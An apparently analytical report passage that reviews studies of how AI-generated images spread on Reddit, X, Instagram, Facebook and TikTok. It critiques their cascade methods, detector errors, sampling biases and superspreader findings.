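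A second classifier, built on an existing image model, was trained to detect AI-generated images. Its training set had 10,421 real images and 2,421 fake ones, but only 202 of each came from Reddit. The team tested six versions on 109 images from AMMeBa, a Google dataset of media used in misinformation, and kept the best, which was right 91% of the time. With so few images, sampling error alone means its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Choosing the best version on the same images also inflates its score slightly. The paper doesn't give separate error rates for real and AI-generated images, so its counts can't be corrected with the formula given earlier.

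Next, the team grouped posts into cascades. Two posts went into the same cascade if any of these rules applied:

- They used the same image address.
- One was a crosspost of the other.
- The same author had posted both, and the images looked similar.

This gave 1,804 cascades. The team sorted the posts in each cascade by time and assigned every post except the first a parent, the post it was presumed to have copied. The parent was the post named in the crosspost or, if the post wasn't a crosspost, the one immediately before it.

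### Structural virality

A picture can reach 1,000 people because one popular account posts it, or because friends pass it along in small groups. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a number to tell these patterns apart. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of posts in a cascade, where distance is the number of parent links separating them:

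structural virality = sum of the distances between all pairs / number of pairs

Five posts make ten pairs. In a star, four people copy the original directly. The original is one step from each copy (four pairs), and any two copies are two steps apart (six pairs). The structural virality is

(4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 16 / 10 = 1.6

In a chain, each person copies the one before. Four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart, and the two ends are four steps apart:

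(4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 20 / 10 = 2.0

The gap in structural virality between a star and a chain widens as cascades grow. A star of n posts scores 2(n − 1)/n, which stays below 2, while a chain scores (n + 1)/3, which grows without limit. With 27 posts, the star scores 1.9 and the chain 9.3.

The measure does not depend on which post came first. A chain of five posts has a value of 2.0 whether the original is at one end or in the middle, with two copies on each side. *Go viral or go broadcast* (2020) notes that several different five-post cascades share a value for this reason, and proposes an alternative that counts only the distances from each post to its descendants.

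### The reported results

Chauhan and colleagues report these averages for each class of cascade (with hours converted to days here):

| Flags | Posts | Depth | Structural virality | Days to first repost | Lifespan in days | Subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.32 | 1.32 | 0.19 | 5 | 49 | 1.001 |
| AI-generated only | 5.13 | 4.13 | 0.74 | 15 | 84 | 1.000 |
| Misinformation only | 2.58 | 1.58 | 0.56 | 99 | 92 | 1.009 |
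| Both | 26.96 | 25.96 | 7.14 | 58 | 577 | 1.106 |

Cascades flagged as both AI and misinformation were about five times as large as those flagged only as AI and ten times as large as those flagged only as misinformation, and they lasted by far the longest. The team concludes that AI-enhanced misinformation spreads faster and further. They base the claim about speed on how long reposting took to peak, which was 174 hours for these cascades and at least 944 hours for the other classes. But the first repost in these cascades took 58 days on average, compared with 5 days in cascades with no flag.

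The pattern was different for single posts, where those with only the misinformation flag had the highest average score (Reddit's count of upvotes), at 35,567. Posts with both the misinformation and AI flags averaged 22,991, those with neither flag 6,321, and those with only the AI flag 1,809.

These averages could reflect forum size, since posts in larger forums can collect more votes. The paper doesn't report how many flagged posts came from each subreddit, so it can't rule this out. It also doesn't give the AI-generated share for any of the five forums, which would have been useful for r/conspiracy in particular. Even unflagged posts have high scores, which suggests that the team collected mainly popular posts.

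The paper doesn't report the number of cascades in each class either, but its totals limit how many could have both flags. If all the other cascades averaged 2.32 posts, the smallest average of any class, the 5,660 posts could include at most 59 cascades with both flags. If 200 cascades were AI-only, the limit would fall to about 37. The main finding is therefore based on a few dozen cascades, and one or two very large ones could account for much of the average.

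### Chains built into the method

Suppose 26 people see the same picture at the top of r/conspiracy and each reposts the link once over the following year. All of them copied the original, so the true cascade is a star with a structural virality of 1.9. The study's rule would instead link each post to the one before it, producing a chain with a structural virality of 9.3.

Nearly all the links probably came from the time-order rule. A crosspost normally goes to a different subreddit, but every AI-only cascade stayed within one subreddit, and cascades with both flags averaged only 1.1 subreddits, so there can't have been many crossposts between the five forums.

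The depth column fits this explanation. Depth normally means the longest line of reposts from the original, so it equals the number of posts minus one only if the cascade is a single chain. In every row of the table, average depth equals average size minus one, which would require every cascade to be a chain.

However, other figures in the paper contradict this. For cascades with both flags, the largest number of direct copies that any post received averages 1.07. In a chain, no post has more than one direct copy, so the average couldn't exceed 1. A structural virality of 7.14 is also too low for pure chains averaging 27 posts. The depth column may count reposts regardless of the cascade's shape.

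The first row has a bigger problem. Any cascade with at least one repost has a structural virality of 1 or more, so an average of 0.19 means that at most 19% of the unflagged cascades contained a repost (if single posts count as zero). Those cascades would need to average about eight posts each to bring the overall average size up to 2.32. Chains of eight posts have a structural virality of 3, which would put the class average near 0.57, three times the reported figure. The timing columns are also inconsistent, since a cascade that lasted only 92 days can't get its first repost after 99. The team may have averaged some columns over different sets of cascades.

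Guessing which earlier post led to a repost is difficult on every platform. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt about 28,000 cascades of true and false news on Twitter under different assumptions. The more weight they gave to recent posts as likely sources, the deeper the cascades became and the higher their structural virality. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, they also compared their reconstructions with those from an earlier method. On average, fewer than a fifth of the links found by either method appeared in both. They couldn't say which version was right, because nobody has a record of what people saw before reposting.

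The Reddit study always chose the latest post, which is the extreme case of favoring recent ones. Goel and colleagues also chose the latest poster, but only from the accounts that the reposter followed. They could check many of their guesses against posts that credited someone by name, and about 95% of those guesses were right. Reddit has no comparable public record of who follows whom.

Their Twitter results also make an average structural virality of 7.14 look odd for cascades of 27 posts. For pictures posted in 2011 and 2012, the median stayed below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 reposts or more.

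Reddit records who replies to whom in the comments, so researchers can trace a discussion without guessing. *Conspiracy vs science* (2020) used these replies to build trees from more than 1.4 million posts and 18 million comments on r/conspiracy and r/science. In its examples, the conspiracy discussion runs many replies deep, while most comments in the science discussion reply to a few central ones. However, a long discussion under one post doesn't mean that an image has spread.

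### Too many posts in some cascades and too few in others

Under the rule about authors, images can count as a cascade without spreading. If one person posts 27 similar AI-generated pictures of the same politician over a year and a half, the study could count them as a cascade of 27, even if nobody else reposted them. The cascades with both flags lasted 19 months on average and mostly stayed in one subreddit, as a persistent hobbyist's posts would. Some people do post that persistently. In the art forums described earlier, one account made about a tenth of all disclosed AI posts.

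The rule about image addresses, by contrast, undercounts reposts. A fresh upload gets a new address, so the study would miss most copies that people saved and uploaded themselves. It would also miss a picture that moved from r/conspiracy to X or to a forum outside the five.

For these reasons, the low number of subreddits per cascade is weak evidence that images stay in one community. The counts do contradict the paper's claim that AI-generated images reach more communities. The paper cites an average of 1.106 subreddits, but that figure is for cascades with both flags, and AI-only cascades averaged exactly one. At most 59 cascades had both flags, so 1.106 corresponds to at most about six crossings into another subreddit.

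### Propaganda posters labeled as misinformation

The misinformation flag has a problem because its training data labels each post by the subreddit it came from. For *r/Fakeddit* (2019), Nakamura, Levy and Wang gathered just over a million posts from 22 subreddits and labeled everything from r/theonion as satire, for example, and everything from r/usnews as true.

One of the 22 subreddits was r/propagandaposters, and Fakeddit labels every post from it as misleading content. A classifier trained on this data can learn that titles in that forum's style signal misinformation. Chauhan and colleagues applied their classifier to the same forum, where it could flag a real wartime poster with an accurate title just because the title resembles the others.

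The AI detector might also make more mistakes on posters, since a painted figure with smooth colors can look like an AI-generated image. If so, some of the cascades with both flags could be well-known historical posters that members have reshared for years, which would explain the long lifespans. A count of flags by subreddit would show whether this is the case.

Large cascades are also more likely to get both flags by chance. The paper doesn't explain how a cascade gets its flags, but suppose one flagged post is enough to flag the whole cascade. If different people post an AI-generated picture under different titles, and each post has a 10% chance of a misinformation flag, a cascade of two posts has a 19% chance of at least one such flag and a cascade of 27 has a 94% chance. Most small cascades would then be flagged only as AI, while most large ones would have both flags. Cascades with both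 flags would therefore tend to be much larger, even if misinformation had no effect on spread.

### Many of the posts are older than the tools

Posts with only the AI flag were 1,313 days old on average when the team collected its data. The paper doesn't give the collection date, but the team accessed its training datasets in July 2025. If the team collected the posts then, their average date would be December 2021, before text-to-image tools reached the public. Even if it collected them in December 2025, the average would be around May 2022, some months before Stable Diffusion was released.

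Some older posts could still contain AI-generated faces or face swaps, especially on r/deepfakes. The posts also vary in age. The paper lists the standard deviation as 778 hours, but the unit is more likely days. If so, a fair number of the posts would date from 2023 or later, whereas a deviation of 778 hours would place nearly all of them within a few months of the average.

The unflagged posts averaged 1,326 days old, a difference of only 13 days from the flagged posts. AI-generated images were rare before 2022 and common afterwards, so if the detector had mostly found such images, the flagged posts should be clearly newer. The small difference suggests that many of the flags are false alarms.

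### A near-perfect prediction

The team also trained models to predict which cascades would become viral, as measured by structural virality. The best model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen viral cascade higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In the paper's chart, the strongest predictors were the numbers of AI-flagged and misinformation-flagged posts in each cascade. Both numbers grow with the size of the cascade, and so does structural virality when most posts form chains. A cascade with 20 flagged posts must contain at least 20 posts, and if it is a chain, its structural virality is at least 7. A model can therefore do very well just by using these counts as a measure of cascade size.

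The paper is inconsistent here, because its methods section describes averaging post features within each cascade, which would weaken their link with size. But the counts described with the chart would also reveal the outcome because they cover the whole life of a cascade. A moderator trying to predict on the first day whether an image will spread wouldn't have them. A fairer test would use only data from the first few hours and compare the model with a simple one based on the number of posts so far.

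*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, a study of X, adjusts structural virality for cascade size. The Reddit study could have done the same, but that wouldn't correct wrong guesses about which earlier post each repost came from.

Prediction was weaker for single posts, with an AUC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 87%. The model had to pick out the top 20% of posts, so labeling every post as ordinary would have been 80% accurate. The team ranked posts by upvotes plus comments, divided by the post's age in hours. Because the posts are more than three years old on average, this score mostly reflects their lifetime total of upvotes and comments rather than early attention, as the team describes it.

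Visual noise was the best predictor of a popular post. The team suggests that small imperfections make a picture look authentic. But it took its visual measurements from thumbnails, so some of the noise may come from how Reddit shrinks and compresses images.

### Matching copies by fingerprint

Researchers had partly solved the problem of tracing copied images years before these AI tools existed. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) traced memes across Twitter, Reddit, 4chan's /pol/ and Gab, a social network with very little moderation. It used 160 million images posted between July 2016 and July 2017.

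Their method, perceptual hashing, gives each picture a 64-bit fingerprint, a string of 0s and 1s based on its broad patterns of light and dark. An ordinary file checksum changes completely if one pixel changes, but a perceptual hash stays nearly the same after resizing or recompression. The researchers compared pictures by counting the bits that differ, with a limit of 8 for a match. They print the fingerprints of several versions of a frog meme, and the first two differ in 6 bits, so those two match.

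A program then grouped similar pictures from /pol/, Gab and The_Donald, a pro-Trump subreddit. Depending on the forum, 63% to 69% of the images had too few close matches to form a group. The researchers compared the most typical picture in each group with the galleries of Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, and found a match for about 12,600 groups. Three researchers checked 200 of these groups by hand and judged 89% correctly matched. Finally, the team searched for the same pictures on Twitter and the rest of Reddit.

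Fingerprinting images takes little computing time. Comparing a Twitter image with all the named groups took 14 milliseconds, so checking the 5,660 posts in the Reddit study at that speed would take less than a minute and a half.

### Estimating influence between forums

Fingerprints can show that a picture appeared on /pol/ on Monday and on Twitter on Tuesday, but the person who posted it on Twitter may have found it somewhere else. Zannettou and colleagues estimated each forum's influence with a Hawkes process, a statistical model of events that make further events more likely. Each forum has a background rate of posts, which covers new memes and pictures brought in from places outside the model. Each post then briefly raises the expected rate of posts on its own forum and on the others.

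The strength of this effect is called a weight. A weight of 0.1 from /pol/ to Twitter would mean that ten posts of a meme on /pol/ lead to an average of one additional post on Twitter. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) used the same kind of model to track a single antisemitic caricature between forums.

When a new post appears, the model divides the credit among the background rate and the earlier posts, according to how much each contributed to the posting rate at that moment. It also traces credit back through several steps, so if a picture went from /pol/ to Reddit and then to Twitter, /pol/ gets part of the credit for the tweet.

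| Community | Meme posts | Posts caused elsewhere, per 100 meme posts |
|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | 1,574,045 | 4.4 |
| Twitter | 865,885 | 5.0 |
| Reddit, without The_Donald | 581,803 | 12.3 |
| The_Donald | 81,924 | 46.1 |
| Gab | 44,918 | 9.1 |

By these estimates, /pol/ caused about 69,000 posts elsewhere and The_Donald about 38,000, although /pol/ had posted 19 times as many memes. Most pictures on /pol/ did not spread elsewhere. The_Donald was even more effective with political memes, causing 54 posts elsewhere for every 100 of its own.

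These fringe forums still accounted for only a small part of what people posted on the larger platforms. The model traced 78% of political meme posts on Reddit to Reddit itself and 8.7% to /pol/. It traced 84% of those on Twitter to Twitter itself and 6.3% to /pol/. The study's design should have favored the fringe forums, because it included only memes that had appeared on /pol/, Gab or The_Donald.

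Morina and Bernstein (2022), in *A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes*, looked for the origins of memes across the public English-language web. For one month they collected everything posted in communities that mainly share memes, and kept 906,481 images. The 10% of communities most central in the web's network of links were the source in 62% of the cases where a meme spread to another community. This is evidence against the idea that most popular memes start on the fringe, though the researchers couldn't see private groups.

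They also found that results from one platform may not hold for the whole web. Across the web, memes from central communities were more likely to spread at all but traveled less far, after adjusting for community size and activity. Within Reddit alone, both relationships were reversed. The AI study covers only five subreddits, so its results may be of little use for understanding how images travel between platforms.

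### Applying these methods to AI-generated images

Fingerprinting images would let researchers find many of the fresh uploads that the Reddit study missed, and separate copies of one picture from a series of similar pictures by the same author. If they also fingerprinted images from X and 4chan, they could tell whether a picture on r/conspiracy had started there or come from elsewhere. The fake photograph of Epstein in Tel Aviv, for example, appeared in a Reddit forum for AI images before it spread on X.

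The method can miss the link between a picture and another that it inspired, which matters more for AI-generated images than for older memes. Someone who likes a picture can ask a generator for another version with the same people and scene but a different layout, and the two fingerprints may then have little in common. Heavy cropping can also prevent a match. Newer methods that compare the content of pictures would catch more of these cases, but they could also link images that people made independently after the same news event.

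News events also cause problems for the influence model. If a politician's arrest prompts people on both r/conspiracy and X to generate pictures within the same hour, the model may attribute influence to whichever community posted slightly earlier. Researchers could reduce this error by letting the model's background rate rise during major events.

The model also needs many posts of each picture. Zannettou and colleagues had about 250 posts per group of images, while the Reddit study's cascades averaged about three posts. Researchers could combine many AI-generated images into one model for each topic. This would make the estimate more stable but lose the history of individual pictures.

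## Do AI-generated images spread further than other images?

Whether AI-generated images spread further depends on what they are compared with. Among posts that X users have flagged as misleading, AI-generated ones get more views, likes and reposts than the rest. But AI-generated images got far fewer views than other images posted on X about Canada's 2025 election. Both findings can be right, largely because people rarely flag posts that few people have seen.

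### Flagged posts on X

The 82,076 posts with published Community Notes that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had more than 168 billion views, or about 2 million each on average. The AI-generated posts did better than the others on every measure:

| Measure | Difference in averages | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +40% | +12% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |

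The adjusted figures come from a regression, which estimates how much the counts would differ between posts that are otherwise alike. It adjusted for each post's topic, tone, believability and potential harm (all judged by Gemma 3), whether the post had a picture or video, and the month. It also adjusted for the author's follower count, how many accounts the author followed, the account's age and whether it was verified.

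Account size doesn't explain the raw advantage, since the accounts behind AI-generated posts averaged about 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for the others. Content probably explains a good part of it. Entertainment posts and hard-to-believe posts both tended to get more views, and AI-generated posts were more often of both kinds. Gemma 3 rated 77% of AI-generated posts as low in believability, compared with 62% of the others.

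It is debatable whether a comparison should adjust for the attention that outlandish pictures attract. If people use AI because it lets them make such pictures, that attention is part of AI's effect on a post.

The adjusted advantage remained when the analysis used only labels that Gemma 3 had assigned with high confidence. But the figures cover AI-generated video, audio and text as well as images. They are also differences in average counts, which a few very popular posts can raise, so they don't directly support the paper's conclusion that AI-generated posts are "more likely to go viral".

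Chrysidis and colleagues measured that more directly with CONVEX. They added up each post's likes, reposts and replies, and called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month. They did this separately for images and videos, then calculated

virality share = category's share of viral posts / category's share of all posts

An image type's virality share is its percentage of a month's viral flagged images divided by its percentage of all flagged images that month. If AI-generated images make up 16% of flagged images but 25% of the viral ones, their virality share is 25 / 16 = 1.56. AI-generated images also averaged 1.56 in the data, compared with 1.02 for edited images and 0.91 for miscaptioned ones. For videos, the averages were 1.25 for AI-generated, 1.13 for edited and 0.97 for miscaptioned.

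By definition, 1% of all posts are viral, so these ratios imply that about 1.56% of flagged AI-generated images went viral, compared with about 0.91% of miscaptioned images. The AI-generated images were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to go viral.

The monthly ratios are based on few posts. CONVEX has roughly 2,000 image entries a month, so about 20 count as viral. About three of those would be AI-generated if AI-generated images went viral at the average rate, and about five would be at a ratio of 1.56. In a month with few AI-generated images, a single popular one could produce a very high ratio. However, AI-generated images were over-represented in most months, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the regression, this comparison doesn't adjust for followers or topic.

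### Likes or reposts?

Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI-generated posts owe their success more to likes than to reposts and replies. They put the three counts on a common scale within each month, added the scores for reposts and replies, and subtracted twice the score for likes, so a lower result means that likes made up more of a post's engagement. Miscaptioned posts, which pair a real photograph with a false caption, had consistently higher median scores than AI-generated ones, meaning they tended to draw more replies and reposts relative to likes.

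This affects what "viral" means in the same study. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues collected had about seven likes for every repost. If CONVEX is similar, likes make up most of the total used to classify a post as viral, and the ratio of 1.56 mostly shows that some AI-generated images get a lot of likes. It is weaker evidence that people repost them. Likes can still help a post spread indirectly, because X's ranking algorithm uses them to select which posts to show.

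The raw averages from the 82,076 posts fit this pattern. AI-generated posts had 40% more views but only 17% more reposts, or about 17% fewer reposts per view. After adjustment, they had 12% more views and 16% more reposts, so the gap disappears. It may therefore be due more to the posts' subjects than to their being AI-generated.

*The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026) examined posts about Taiwan's Bluebird protests on Threads, Meta's rival to X, and found that visuals other than photographs got a substantial boost in reposts. Many of them were AI-generated animals and plants that served as protest symbols, and supporters reposted them to mobilise others. The paper measured the boost for all non-photographic visuals together, not for AI-generated images alone.

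### Views in the Canadian election

Livernoche and colleagues flagged 7.9% of the election image posts they collected on X, and those posts drew 0.5% of the views. For every 1,000 posts and 100,000 views, that means:

- 79 flagged posts shared 500 views, or about 6.3 each.
- 921 other posts shared 99,500 views, or about 108 each.

The average flagged post therefore got about 6% as many views as the average unflagged one (6.3 / 108 = 0.058). Because the 0.5% is rounded, the true ratio could be between about 5% and 6.5%.

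This calculation requires both percentages to cover the same posts, and they very nearly do. The team counted posts during election week but collected the view counts six months later, when similar shares of flagged and unflagged posts had been deleted. Excluding the deleted posts lowers the flagged share from 7.9% to 7.8%, and the ratio stays at about 6%. The paper describes the 0.5% as a share of "all views on X", but the team collected only election posts with images, so it must be a share of those posts' views.

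The detector's errors matter more. It missed 22% of the AI-generated images in its test, which implies that about 2% of all image posts on X were AI-generated but unflagged. If those posts drew average numbers of views, they would raise the AI-generated share of views from the measured 0.5% to about 2.5%. An average AI-generated post would then have drawn about a quarter as many views as an ordinary one. That is still clearly fewer, but the 6% figure applies only to the images the detector caught.

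The comparison doesn't adjust for who posted the images, either. Accounts that posted many flagged images mostly had modest followings, while the unflagged posts include those of any news organisations and party leaders in the collection. Follower counts might therefore explain much of the gap in views. Politics doesn't explain it, because flagged posts got fewer views among both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. Results for likes and reposts were similar.

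Realistic fabricated images were a partial exception. They got more views than most other categories of flagged images, such as defamatory and hateful ones, but not more than harmless jokes or non-political pictures. The paper gives no evidence that they got more views than real photographs. Politically harmful images, which presumably include the fabricated ones, together drew only 0.1% of views.

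Livernoche and colleagues conclude that a few credible fakes are more dangerous than many crude ones. The view counts are consistent with that, but they can't measure whether viewers believed the images. The detector may also have missed the most realistic fakes, in which case their audience would be larger than measured.

### Memes on Instagram

Format mattered more than AI use for engagement with 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US election. Chang and colleagues used regressions to predict each post's likes and comments from its format, its themes and the account's follower count. Memes got 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more engagement than other images. AI-generated images that weren't memes got less engagement than comparable non-AI images.

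AI-generated memes did better than these two results would suggest. The regression included an interaction term, which measures whether being both AI-generated and a meme adds something beyond the separate effects, and it was positive. AI-generated memes beat ordinary memes only if the interaction is larger than the penalty on AI-generated images. If the penalty were 0.10 and the interaction 0.15, for example, an AI-generated meme would come out 0.05 ahead of an ordinary one. Chang and colleagues describe the overall result as a slight boost. In their results section they say it was larger for likes, but in their discussion they say it was larger for comments.

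To make a meme, someone has to choose a picture, add words and fit both to a joke that other people will recognise. The team suggests that AI-generated pictures spread because of this human work. It is also possible that people who are good at making memes have started using AI tools, and that their posts would have done well anyway. The detector's mistakes, which may be about as numerous as the AI-generated images, would also tend to make any difference between the groups look smaller.

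### Party posts and search results

In Germany, parties' AI-generated posts got more engagement than their other posts. Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, collected all 68,994 posts that German party accounts published on Facebook and Instagram in the four weeks before the February 2025 election. Human coders confirmed 945 of them as AI-generated. The engagement advantage was about the same for major and minor parties.

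Nobody had to flag a post for it to enter this sample, so the result can't come from a tendency to flag popular posts. But more than half of the 945 came from the far-right AfD, which gets high engagement on social media anyway. The regressions adjusted for this by giving each party its own baseline. However, a party's national page and its village branches shared that baseline, so some of the advantage could come from differences between accounts within a party. All the AI-generated posts also had a picture or video, while some of the Facebook posts in the comparison may not have.

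On TikTok, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that search results containing AI-generated imagery had been shared about 1.15 times as often as other results, even though they were newer on average and so probably had less time to collect shares. However, the study included only the top 30 results for each search term, and AI-generated videos that TikTok ranked lower could have been shared much less.

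### Responses to prominent accounts

In the 2024 US election study, Chen and colleagues also looked at the tone of responses to the 128 "superspreaders", the accounts whose AI-generated images people reposted most. Their posts with AI-generated images drew more positive and less toxic (rude or abusive) responses than their posts with other images.

Comparing posts by the same accounts is a strength, because both kinds of post start with much the same followers. However, the subjects may differ. If an account uses AI for heroic portraits of its candidate and real photographs for stories about crime, the portraits will get warmer replies regardless of how they were made. Chang and colleagues found that AI-generated faces on Instagram looked slightly happier than real ones, and that real faces looked about 5% angrier, though the software that measured this was trained only on real faces and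 may misread generated ones. Less negative content would tend to bring less hostile replies.

The finding also applies only to accounts with a record of successful AI-generated images, because the team selected accounts on that basis. Their followers presumably like or at least tolerate such images, so an ordinary user who posts one may get a different response or none.

### How flagging changes the comparison

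Notes go mostly to posts that already have an audience, so samples of flagged posts leave out the many AI-generated images that nobody noticed. The Canadian collection includes such images, except those posted by the smallest accounts.

This can reverse a result. Suppose people post 100 misleading AI-generated images and 100 misleading real ones, and volunteers flag everything that passes 10,000 views:

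| Type of image | Views | Average for all | Average for flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 95 get 100 each, 5 get 100,000 each | 5,095 | 100,000 |
| Real | 50 get 1,000 each, 50 get 40,000 each | 20,500 | 40,000 |

The AI-generated images get a quarter of the views overall, but the flagged AI-generated images get two and a half times as many views as the flagged real images.

Flagging favours AI-generated images here because their views are more uneven, but it doesn't always do so. It would also favour them if people recognised them only after more views. If volunteers typically notice a miscaptioned photograph after 20,000 views but an AI-generated image only after 50,000, the flagged AI-generated images will have more views even if both kinds spread equally well. There is some evidence of such a delay on X, where AI-generated images get their first note later and tend to come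 from smaller accounts.

The studies also use different comparison groups for AI-generated images. Drolsbach et al. and Chrysidis et al. compare them with other misleading posts, while Livernoche et al. compare them with all other election images. The results may not conflict, because an AI-generated picture can easily spread further than an old riot photograph with a false caption but less far than a party leader's campaign photo.

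The flagged AI-generated posts had more views even before adjusting for account size, so the adjustment doesn't explain why the studies' results differ. The selection of flagged posts can't explain all of the difference either, because the German and Instagram studies both used unflagged posts and their results still differ for AI-generated images that aren't memes. Professional party material and the general mix of election posts on Instagram may be too different to compare. The Reddit cascades discussed earlier don't help answer the question, because the method itself tended to produce long chains.

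### Averages and typical posts

The Canadian ratio of 6% compares averages, and a few very popular posts can pull an average far above what most posts get. Suppose every AI-generated post gets 600 views, while 999 of 1,000 ordinary posts get 1,000 views each and one gets about 9 million. The ordinary posts then have an average of about 10,000 views and a median of 1,000, so the AI-generated posts get 6% of the average but 60% of the median.

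Ranking images by average likes can give a very different order from ranking them by median likes. Chang and colleagues list both figures for twelve kinds of image posted by leading Instagram accounts. Images about abortion had the lowest average, at 8,447 likes, and the highest median, at 4,097. Memes averaged 11,653 likes, but their median was only 426.

Livernoche and colleagues plotted the full range of view counts, and flagged posts got fewer views both typically and on average. They don't report the medians, so the typical gap could be much smaller than the averages suggest. The adjusted figures from the 82,076 flagged posts also concern averages, and the CONVEX ratio covers only the top 1%, so neither describes a typical AI-generated image. AI-generated images could be more likely than others both to be ignored and to become hugely popular, which would fit most of the evidence from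 X. One week of Canadian posts is too little data to rule out rare successes.

### What data would settle the question

To test whether AI-generated images spread further than other images, researchers would need every post from a large sample of accounts, including posts that nobody saw. They would also need hand-checked labels for a random subset of these posts, and view counts for every post at the same ages, such as one day and one week. They could then report medians as well as averages, and analyze realistic fakes separately from cartoons and memes.

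Comparing each account's AI-generated images with its own other images would remove most of the effect of follower counts. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) made this kind of comparison for text and found that posts with more signs of AI writing got more reactions and comments than the same authors' other posts. But the posts with more signs of AI writing were also longer and more often included requests to comment, share or follow, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of AI.

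An experiment could test whether AI-generated images spread further than other images. A campaign or charity could write several hundred posts and randomly give each one either an AI-generated picture or a photograph of the same subject. With enough posts, any consistent difference in views or reposts would come from the pictures. That would test only one account's followers, so several organisations with different audiences would have to take part. X could also report how many views came from followers and how many from the ranking algorithm, which outsiders can't see. If AI-generated images do well mainly because the algorithm promotes well-liked posts, a change to the algorithm could alter the result even if people's tastes stayed the same.

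## Who posts these images, and what sets off a surge?

Chen and colleagues found that 10% of image sharers, roughly 40,000 accounts, posted 80% of the AI-generated images in X posts about the 2024 US election.

The 10% of accounts that posted 80% of the AI-generated images must be a tenth of all accounts that posted images, not a tenth of those that posted AI-generated ones. GPT-4o flagged about 275,000 images as AI-generated, from 88,045 accounts. If a tenth of those accounts had posted 80% of the flagged images, the other 79,000 accounts would have posted only 55,000 images, or less than one each, which is impossible because every account posted at least one. A tenth of all image-posting accounts is about 40,000, nearly half of the accounts that posted any AI-generated image. Those 40,000 accounts averaged five or six flagged images each over three months, and the other accounts with flagged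 images averaged about one.

The sharing of other kinds of content is far more concentrated among a few users. Chen and colleagues cite research on the 2016 US election that found 0.1% of Twitter users shared nearly 80% of the fake news.

Part of the concentration may also come from detector errors. At a false positive rate of 4%, someone who posts 500 ordinary pictures would have about 20 wrongly flagged as AI-generated and look like a heavy user of AI. The paper doesn't report how concentrated the posting of all images is, so it's unclear how much of the pattern comes from some people posting a lot of pictures of any kind.

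### Superspreaders on X

To find the most influential posters, Chen and colleagues used the h-index, which was invented to rank scientists. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. For an account on X, it is the largest number h such that the account has h AI-generated posts with at least h reposts each:

| Account | Reposts of its AI-generated posts | h-index |
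|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 12, 4, 4 and 1 | 4 |
| B | 10,000 on its only such post | 1 |
| C | 1 on each of 200 posts | 1 |

Account A has four posts with at least four reposts each, but not five with at least five. An account scores high on this measure only if many of its posts are widely reposted, so accounts with a single viral post, or with many posts that few people repost, score low.

The team calculated the index for 12,898 accounts that had published at least five posts with images and received at least one repost for an AI-generated image. The top 1% were the 128 superspreaders mentioned earlier.

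Two researchers read the profiles of these accounts and classed 64 as right-leaning, 24 as left-leaning and 40 as unclear. The paper doesn't give the political balance of all the accounts in the collection, so this imbalance could partly reflect who was posting about the election on X. However, the superspreaders of AI-written text in the same collection were almost evenly split, with 77 on the right and 74 on the left. This suggests that the imbalance is specific to images, though the team used a different detector for text.

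Superspreaders of AI-generated images also seem to differ from superspreaders of AI-written text. Among accounts that shared both, heavy use of one only weakly predicted heavy use of the other (a correlation of 0.20).

Of the image superspreaders, 82.8% paid for X Premium, a subscription that gives an account a blue check mark and priority in replies and searches. That priority may have helped them get reposts in the first place. The share may also be high because in August 2024, halfway through the study, X gave paying users a new version of Grok, its built-in chatbot, that could generate pictures of politicians.

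The evidence on automation is weaker. Chen and colleagues used Botometer, a program that scores how much an account behaves like a bot, from 0 to 1. The superspreaders scored higher than other accounts that shared AI-generated images, and their scores clustered around 0.2 and 0.6. Researchers often treat scores above 0.5 as bot-like. But Botometer depended on a data feed that Twitter closed in 2023, so the team could score only accounts created before May 2023, which left out 29 of the 128. Those newer accounts may well include the most disposable ones. The scores for the other 99 presumably reflect behavior from more than a year before the posts in the study. A person who posts all day can also score high.

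The image superspreaders' language was no more toxic than that of other people who shared AI-generated images. X had suspended none of them when the researchers checked, although it had suspended ten of the 175 text superspreaders.

Most of the accounts that posted many AI-generated images on X during Canada's election week in April 2025 had modest followings. Livernoche and colleagues compared the number of flagged images from each account with its follower count, and found that the few large accounts that posted such images did so rarely. Occasional posters mostly shared harmless material, while several of the heaviest posters mainly shared defamatory or conspiratorial images.

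This is consistent with the US results because the two teams selected accounts differently. Someone with 300 followers who posts 40 AI-generated pictures in a week would stand out in the Canadian chart. If nobody reposted the pictures, the same person would have an h-index of zero and wouldn't qualify for the US analysis. A platform that wants fewer such images in people's feeds would get more from looking at the widely reposted accounts in the US analysis, since the prolific accounts in the Canadian chart have hardly any audience.

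### The partisan gap in Canada

The Canadian study's headline comparison is that the detector flagged 9.2% of image posts by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those by left-leaning accounts. Much of this gap comes from where people posted:

| Inferred leaning | X | Bluesky | All posts, including Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6.5% of 27,306 | 2.0% of 36,903 | 3.9% of 64,271 |
| Right | 9.7% of 51,764 | 1.7% of 3,096 | 9.2% of 54,901 |
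| Unknown | 6.5% of 42,098 | 2.7% of 25,171 | 5.0% of 68,606 |

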